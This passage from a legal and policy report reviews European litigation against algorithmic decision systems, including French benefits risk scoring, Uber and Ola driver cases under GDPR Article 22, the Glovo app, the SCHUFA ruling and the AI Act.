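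Xenidis sees another advantage in Article 21. Under the Charter, any limit on a right must have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right, so a company that chose a biased tool for its own convenience might lose before a court weighed the benefits. But she warns that the Court of Justice tends to apply the directives' more familiar tests instead.

Claimants also need evidence, which Xenidis illustrates with a case about exam software. Robin Pocornie, a student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, complained that the software repeatedly failed to detect her face because she was Black, but she could not see its logs. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, combined her experience with research on facial recognition and presumed discrimination, which the university then had to disprove. The Institute also held that flagging someone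 could be a discriminatory harm even if the person lost nothing as a result. That would help a benefit claimant who keeps her payments after an unjustified fraud check. Pocornie lost her claim about the software in October 2023, when the Institute accepted the university's evidence that it had not discriminated against her.

Divij Joshi of University College London contributed an essay on Article 34 of the Charter, which concerns social security and social assistance. That article refers to the rules in EU and national law, so it would probably work better in support of a privacy or equality claim than on its own.

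### The French family benefits algorithm

The most direct successor to SyRI in DFF's portfolio is a challenge to the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), which manages family, housing and minimum-income benefits for more than 12 million people in France. Cnaf scores recipients to choose whom to check. In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations took Cnaf to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. According to DFF's *Discriminatory welfare risk-scoring algorithm*, the fund contributed EUR 20,303 for research and EUR 30,880 for the litigation.

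The claimants say that socio-economic factors dominate the score, so the people with the least money face the most checks. DFF calls this a "double penalty". In their February 2026 brief, La Quadrature du Net (2026) and the other claimants rely on Article 22, argue that the data processing is disproportionate, and allege direct and indirect discrimination. They have more evidence than the SyRI coalition had. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that the claimants obtained an internal Cnaf study from 2025 that recognised discriminatory effects. France's Ombudsperson also sent the court an opinion that, according to DFF, confirmed serious discrimination.

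Cnaf can answer that preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, as the Dutch judges accepted. In April 2026 Cnaf reported that it had detected more than EUR 508.8 million in fraud in 2025, up from EUR 449.2 million the year before. That total does not show how much Cnaf would have found with a less discriminatory method. Published notes from a meeting of its ethics working group (Cnaf, 2025) acknowledge a high risk of litigation over targeting models in Europe and say that a debate about random checks will be hard to avoid. If Cnaf could find nearly as much fraud through random selection, or with a model that left out the disputed factors, it would struggle to show that its current method was necessary.

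Cnaf began using a new model in January 2026 and published its source code. It also set up an ethics committee and a charter on algorithms. The change complicates the case because the claimants are challenging a decision from 2024, when the old model was in use. They requested the old model's code on 28 January and had received no reply when they filed their brief. The internal study covers both models, which may help them argue that the new model did not solve the problem.

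A better-balanced model might not satisfy them either. In an essay on Article 20 of the Charter in DFF's collection, Jens Theilen of Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg warns that equality claims can lead to cosmetic changes that make unjust institutions look legitimate. For instance, Cnaf could adjust its scores until men and women faced equal numbers of checks and still send most of its inspectors to poor households.

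Ten more organisations joined in January 2026. The claimants want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice, whose interpretation would apply across the EU. In January, La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing in the spring. There appears to have been no judgment by late 2026, and DFF lists the litigation as ongoing.

In November 2026 La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced a separate challenge to data sharing between the police and benefits offices. The group says that police requests lead to several thousand benefit checks a year, and that officers need only suspect an unlawful claim to make a request. Police could still trigger these checks if a court ended the scoring.

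### The finding against ING

Banks also score people, using software to help choose which customers and payments to question as part of their legal duty to look for money laundering and terrorist financing. The Digital Freedom Fund's *Case studies* describes a challenge by PILP to Dutch banks whose algorithms led to discrimination against people with "exotic" sounding names. DFF presents it as a case about discrimination against Muslims.

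In July 2024 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found against ING. A name is not a protected characteristic, but it often indicates ethnic origin or religion, so the reasoning about proxies applies. The bank's legal duty gives it a legitimate aim. Whether its method is necessary depends on what triggers the software. A close match with a name on a sanctions list might justify a question to the customer, but questioning a customer because their name sounds foreign would be much harder to defend.

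The finding is not legally binding. The Institute cannot order ING to change its software or compensate customers. Customers seeking either would have to go to a civil court, which could take the finding into account but reach a different conclusion. They can still show the Institute's reasoned finding to the bank, its regulators and a judge.

### A British tool withdrawn before judgment

The British Home Office used an algorithm for about five years to label visa applications red, amber or green. The press revealed it in 2019. The legal campaign group Foxglove and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants sued with DFF's support. According to DFF's *Impact Stories*, they argued that the tool discriminated against people from certain countries and that a red label could delay an application or lead to its rejection.

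The Home Office argued that the tool only allocated applications to staff, who then decided them. This argument is more convincing if red applications simply went to more experienced officials than if the label led officials to expect a refusal, or if they had less time to consider the applicant's evidence. The SyRI judges had faced a similar argument, because a risk report did not decide anything either, but they still found that it had a significant effect. British equality law also lets ministers authorise some distinctions by nationality in immigration, so the claimants could not have been sure of winning.

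In August 2020 the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool and redesign the process, so no judge ruled on the claims. This helped applicants sooner than a judgment and several appeals would have. But the Home Office did not have to accept that the tool was unlawful, and the next group to challenge a sorting algorithm could not cite the case as a precedent.

### Going to court for access to the software

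Some groups have had to sue to learn how a system works. In Poland, the ePaństwo Foundation asked the Ministry of Justice in 2018 for details of the algorithm that assigns cases to judges. Keeping the algorithm secret makes it hard to check whether the government can influence which judge hears a case. The ministry refused, and DFF supported the foundation's appeal.

The Digital Freedom Fund (DFF) reports that in July 2021 the "Supreme Court" ordered the ministry to provide the details and held that the algorithm was public information. The ruling probably came from the Supreme Administrative Court, a separate body, because DFF says the appeal was pending there. DFF also says the case helped persuade the Ministry of Digital Affairs to make public bodies assess risks before they introduce algorithms. The ruling gave people the means to investigate whether cases were allocated fairly, but did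 not itself establish whether they were.

In Spain, Civio sought the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Lower courts sided with the government, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered it to give Civio access. DFF published Civio's account of the dispute on its blog but does not appear to have funded the case, which is not in its index of supported cases.

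A claimant can sometimes win without seeing the code, as the SyRI coalition did. Before the trial, the coalition had tried to obtain the algorithm and indicators through a freedom of information request, and the State's secrecy later counted against the State. Arguing from secrecy works well under Article 8, which requires safeguards against abuse, but a discrimination claim usually requires some evidence of how the system treats different groups.

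### Policing cases with no reported ruling

The Digital Freedom Fund (DFF) has supported a challenge to Amsterdam's Top 400 programme, which profiles minors and young adults to predict who is most likely to commit serious crimes. DFF says the programme disproportionately targets marginalised people. In Italy, the organisation StraLi has been preparing to challenge police and judicial authorities' use of facial recognition.

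Neither project appears to have led to a court ruling. The Italian work is at the research stage, so it cannot yet show whether the police use is lawful. Unlike SyRI, the Top 400 programme may expose a teenager listed as a likely offender to years of police attention over crimes he has not committed.

### Obstacles in migration cases

Civil society groups bring most of the challenges to automated systems in migration, because the people affected have few means to fight them. An asylum seeker who risks deportation may also have more urgent concerns than how a ministry processes data. The groups face the same shortages of information and technical help that litigators described at DFF's events, and authorities can withhold documents by citing national security or a supplier's trade secrets. Unless the groups overcome these obstacles, they cannot bring a case to court.

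In 2021 Greece's migration ministry revealed plans for two systems, Hyperion and Kentauros, at its centres for asylum seekers. The systems would combine biometric data, cameras, drones and software that analyses behaviour, but the ministry published little about them. The digital rights group Homo Digitalis and others complained to the national data protection authority, which fined the ministry EUR 175,000 in 2024. Such complaints are meant to be cheaper and quicker than going to court, but authorities in different countries handle them inconsistently.

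DFF's grants can pay for some of the missing work. The Border Violence Monitoring Network and I Have Rights, a refugee law clinic, are using a grant to prepare a case about surveillance at the centre on Samos. The earlier German research on asylum seekers' phones led to a favourable judgment, which shows that such preparation can succeed. Success still depends on finding refugees willing to sue the state that is deciding whether they can stay.

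## Data protection cases over platform work, and the new EU rules

Drivers and couriers who work through apps have relied mainly on data protection law, and their cases have tested Article 22 of the GDPR more directly than the SyRI case did. An app can assign work, set the pay and close a worker's account, sometimes without the worker speaking to anyone at the company.

### What Article 22 requires

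A claimant who relies on Article 22 has to establish that:

- there was a decision about her;
- a computer made it alone, with no meaningful human involvement;
- it had legal effects or affected her in a similarly significant way.

As Privacy Laws & Business (2025) explains, legal effects usually involve a person's status, entitlements or contractual rights. Automated screening of job applicants can have a similarly significant effect. An automated decision does not have to involve profiling; a speeding fine based purely on a camera's evidence can be one.

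Even then, a company may automate the decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards.

Article 15 gives people a related right of access. They can ask whether an organisation makes such decisions about them and, if it does, demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". A courier who does not know why an app cut her shifts will struggle to contest the cut. But the company may not have to explain the software if it persuades a court that an employee really made the decision, so much of the litigation has been about what the employee did.

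### The 2021 rulings on Uber and Ola

Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps gig workers obtain and use their data, coordinated claims in Amsterdam against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers wanted their data partly to prove they were employees by showing how closely the companies' software managed them.

The Amsterdam District Court decided three cases in March 2021. In the Ola case, it considered a system that automatically deducted money from drivers when it classed a ride as invalid. The judges held that these deductions significantly affected the drivers and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria and their role in the decisions. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *The Ola & Uber judgments*, knew of no earlier European ruling that required such an explanation. The drivers had less success challenging the systems that matched them with passengers,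 because the judges thought the drivers had not shown a significant enough effect.

The remaining case concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its software looked for fraud using dozens of rules and passed its findings to an operational risk team. Two employees then had to examine other facts before confirming or ruling out fraud.

The District Court accepted that people had made these decisions because the drivers had not contested Uber's description of the team, and Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven. The drivers therefore also lost their claim to an explanation.

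In April 2021 the same court ordered Uber to reinstate other drivers within a week (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). Uber had not defended that claim, so the order is weak evidence of how the court would have ruled if it had.

### How the appeal court judged the human review

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different conclusion for three of the four drivers in the fraud case. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the judges saw no evidence that it had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. The court described the review as little more than "a purely symbolic act", as translated by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer. But Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before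 closing the account. The judges accepted that a person had genuinely intervened in that case, and the driver lost.

The District Court had relied on Uber's uncontested account of its procedure, but the appeal judges looked at what Uber's staff had done for each driver. A company would still have a good defence under this approach if its notes showed that an employee had checked a driver's route, phoned him and considered his explanation. A claimant should therefore dispute any general description of human review from the start and ask for the records of her own case.

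### What the companies had to disclose

The appeal court also ruled on how the companies matched drivers with passengers, calculated fares and scored the likelihood of fraud. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the rulings, the judges granted most of the drivers' requests. The companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. For instance, a driver who received few trips might learn that cancellations counted heavily against him, without seeing the source code.

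Uber and Ola objected that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help people evade fraud checks. The judges held that these concerns could not justify withholding everything, because the companies could give a partial explanation.

Metikoš calls the outcome a partial victory because the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. The Austrian data protection authority had read the right more broadly in 2020, when it granted a request about a partly automated decision. Metikoš prefers that interpretation because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes.

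In October 2023, after the drivers had won their case, the District Court found that Uber had still not given two of them, one from Britain and one from Portugal, the required explanations. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), Uber had to pay them EUR 584,000, plus EUR 4,000 for each further day of delay. The judges found that Uber had sufficiently explained its decision about a third driver, as Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) reported.

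### What DFF's grants contributed

The Digital Freedom Fund's *Secret algorithms and hidden data flows violating rights of “gig workers”* lists four grants to Worker Info Exchange. The two research grants totalled EUR 104,753 and the two litigation grants totalled EUR 82,498.

DFF helped drivers pursue an existing dispute with Uber and Ola through the appeal. According to DFF's project page, research in 2020 and 2021 clarified the best legal routes and informed several other cases, and a litigation grant then supported the case that reached a hearing in May 2022 and succeeded in April 2023. DFF's review of its grants up to 2024 overstates the role of a 2021 research grant by saying that the litigation "stemmed from" it, because the drivers had already gone to court in 2020.

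The wider effects are harder to attribute. The Digital Freedom Fund reports that Uber agreed a formal procedure with Worker Info Exchange for handling data requests and revised its privacy policy several times. DFF also credits the group with persuading Transport for London to stop automatically revoking the licences of drivers whom facial recognition or location checks had flagged for sharing accounts.

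Worker Info Exchange then studied Uber's dynamic pay system with the University of Oxford and found that it had reduced drivers' earnings and increased the company's commission. On 2 September 2026 the group launched a class action in Amsterdam, which alleges that Uber unlawfully automates pay and work allocation. The claim relates to about 241,000 drivers in the EU and Britain, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reports that the claimants also object to Uber's use of past driver data to train the algorithm. Uber rejects the allegations.

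Proving a significant effect may be harder here than in a case about a closed account, because one low fare costs a driver very little. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* suggests that a series of automated steps can together meet the test if they affect someone's livelihood. It also distinguishes between missing out on a particular job and receiving a lower ranking, which can reduce a worker's access to future jobs.

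### The EUR 825 million fine on Uber

The drivers' class action followed a much larger penalty from the Dutch data protection authority, which fined Uber EUR 824.99 million in August 2026 over automated suspensions and account closures. The regulator's case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL, the French data protection authority, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch regulator led the investigation because Uber's main European establishment is in Amsterdam. DFF does not list this complaint among the actions it funded.

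The regulator found no human involvement in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, or in temporary and permanent closures for low customer ratings. Uber plans to appeal. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company denies ever automating permanent closures and says only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure supports Uber's complaint about the size of the fine more than its defence of the practice, and it excludes temporary suspensions for suspected fraud.

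### Evidence from inside the Glovo app

Uber's drivers had to ask the company for information, but researchers in Italy got evidence by examining an app themselves. In 2019 the delivery company Glovo suspended the accounts of some couriers in Turin after they joined a protest. Tracking Exposed, a group that later became Reversing.Works, began looking for proof of surveillance and retaliation. DFF supported the case with EUR 44,500.

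The researchers reverse-engineered the app, meaning they worked out how it operates by studying the finished product. They found that it recorded couriers' locations outside working hours and shared them with Google and other companies. AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo* names two recipients, Braze and mParticle, that Glovo's privacy policy did not mention.

The Italian data protection authority rejected the group's informal warning in 2022 because the data were too old. The researchers collected new evidence in 2023 and wrote a technical report that the authority could check quickly. The authority fined Glovo EUR 5 million in November 2024 and ordered corrective measures. Digital Freedom Fund's *Unlawful location monitoring of Glovo riders* says the authority used the group's findings and also found elements of a breach of Article 22. The researchers believe this was one of the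 first decisions against the ranking and penalising of couriers, though the Amsterdam appeal court had ruled on Uber's automated decisions 19 months earlier.

DFF lists the case as won and does not mention an appeal. Tracking a courier after work is a serious violation, but even if the decision is final, the tracking does not show that Glovo suspended anyone for protesting, which was the original suspicion.

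Reversing.Works has since received EUR 28,355 from DFF to prepare a case in Germany, where food delivery companies engage some workers through intermediaries. DFF's *Data protection violations against platform workers in the food delivery sector* describes plans to conduct technical investigations and encourage workers to complain.

### How two credit-score rulings help claimants

Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice have made it easier to challenge decisions that involve both software and people. DFF does not list either as a case it supported.

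The December 2023 ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused someone a loan because of a poor score. The judges held that SCHUFA's calculation of the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender drew strongly on it, even though the lender made the final decision.

Before that ruling, Gellert and colleagues thought Article 22 arguably did not apply if a bank employee refused a loan on an AI system's recommendation. Claimants can now argue that the recommendation was itself the decision, but they still need evidence that it was decisive, such as figures showing that staff almost never depart from it. A benefits office that used scores only to choose which files to open might argue that its inspectors then decided for themselves. The claimants against the French family benefits agency would also have to show that selection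 for a check is itself significant.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that people are entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles that an organisation actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it may have to show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides what the person can see.

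The ruling applies throughout the EU, so it strengthens the Amsterdam appeal court's position on secrecy, but it does not guarantee access to source code. A short explanation may be more useful than the code to a driver who wants to know why the app lowered his pay, but researchers looking for discrimination across thousands of drivers would need much more.

### What DFF has said about the new EU rules

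The Digital Freedom Fund (DFF) has published little commentary on these laws. In its annual report for 2024, the co-directors described the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, as opening "fresh avenues" against repressive governments and harmful technology. They did not say which provisions litigants should use. DFF does not appear to have published a detailed position on the Platform Work Directive or the proposals to amend the GDPR.

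Worker Info Exchange, a DFF grantee, believes that its cases had a major influence on the Platform Work Directive, based on conversations with staff of the European Parliament's employment committee. This is plausible, because the directive deals with the same problems, but many unions and politicians also campaigned for it. In *Empowering Workers Through Digital Rights* (2021), a post for DFF's blog, Jill Toh, who later joined DFF's Community Peer Group, asked how digital rights groups could support workers against surveillance and algorithmic management.

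### What litigants could use in the AI Act

The AI Act mostly regulates the companies that make AI systems and the organisations that use them. It does not create a new claim for compensation, but several provisions could help someone challenge a decision.

| Provision | Possible use |
|---|---|
| Article 5 | Challenge a banned practice, such as predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling |
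| Article 26 | Show that an employer did not tell workers about a high-risk system |
| Article 27 | Ask whether a public body assessed the risks to fundamental rights |
| Article 85 | Complain to the national authority that enforces the Act |
| Article 86 | Demand an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision |

High-risk systems include many that help manage workers, assess benefit claims or score people's credit. Article 86 of the AI Act could fill part of the gap that Metikoš identified, because it can apply even if a person made the final decision. But it covers only certain high-risk AI systems, and a simple program that follows fixed rules may not count as AI. The Dutch government described SyRI as a simple decision tree, so a similar system might fall outside the AI Act but still be subject to the GDPR.

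In October 2025, two references from national courts about the AI Act were pending at the Court of Justice, according to Privacy Laws & Business. A Bulgarian court asked whether Article 86 gave a customer the right to an explanation of the algorithm used to calculate a phone bill. A Polish court asked whether judges could be independent if nobody could verify the software that assigned their cases. The ePaństwo Foundation had sought information on the same subject.

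The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025. The main high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and welfare. Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, so on that timetable it will probably be of little use until December 2027, and people would have to rely on the GDPR.

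### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive deals more directly with the problems that Uber's drivers raised. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and gives workers a right to an explanation and a review. It also creates a presumption of employment when a platform directs and controls the work. A driver could use these rules without first proving that a computer had acted alone, though the company might still point to an employee who had simply approved the software's choice.

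Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it is not yet clear how many did so. A worker generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that is late, a courier would have to rely on existing national law and ask the court to interpret it in line with the directive. British drivers cannot use the directive at home because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

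### The proposals to change Article 22

The delay to the AI Act was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that also includes amendments to the GDPR. The Commission said it wanted to reduce costs, remove overlapping duties and make the rules clearer, particularly for smaller companies.

Its proposal for Article 22 would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. A driver can currently argue that automatic suspension is unnecessary because an employee could review the evidence first. The amendment would largely remove that argument, although the company would still have to offer human intervention and a chance to contest the decision.

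The Commission also proposed letting organisations refuse access requests, or charge for them, when people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The privacy group noyb, which has received DFF support, objected that an employer could use this against a worker seeking records for a dispute over unpaid hours. Uber could have tried to use such a rule against the drivers who wanted data to prove their employment status. Other digital rights groups argued that the Commission was weakening basic protections in the name of simplification. The GDPR amendments do not appear to have become law by December 2026.

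In an Australian study, Fraser and Stardust (2025) argue for enforcing existing law when new regulation stalls. The Uber and Glovo cases support this approach, since workers and researchers used a law that had applied since 2018 while the AI Act was still under negotiation or not yet fully in force. But the approach depends on existing law staying in place, and the Omnibus would amend the provisions the drivers used, which cover automated decisions and access to data.
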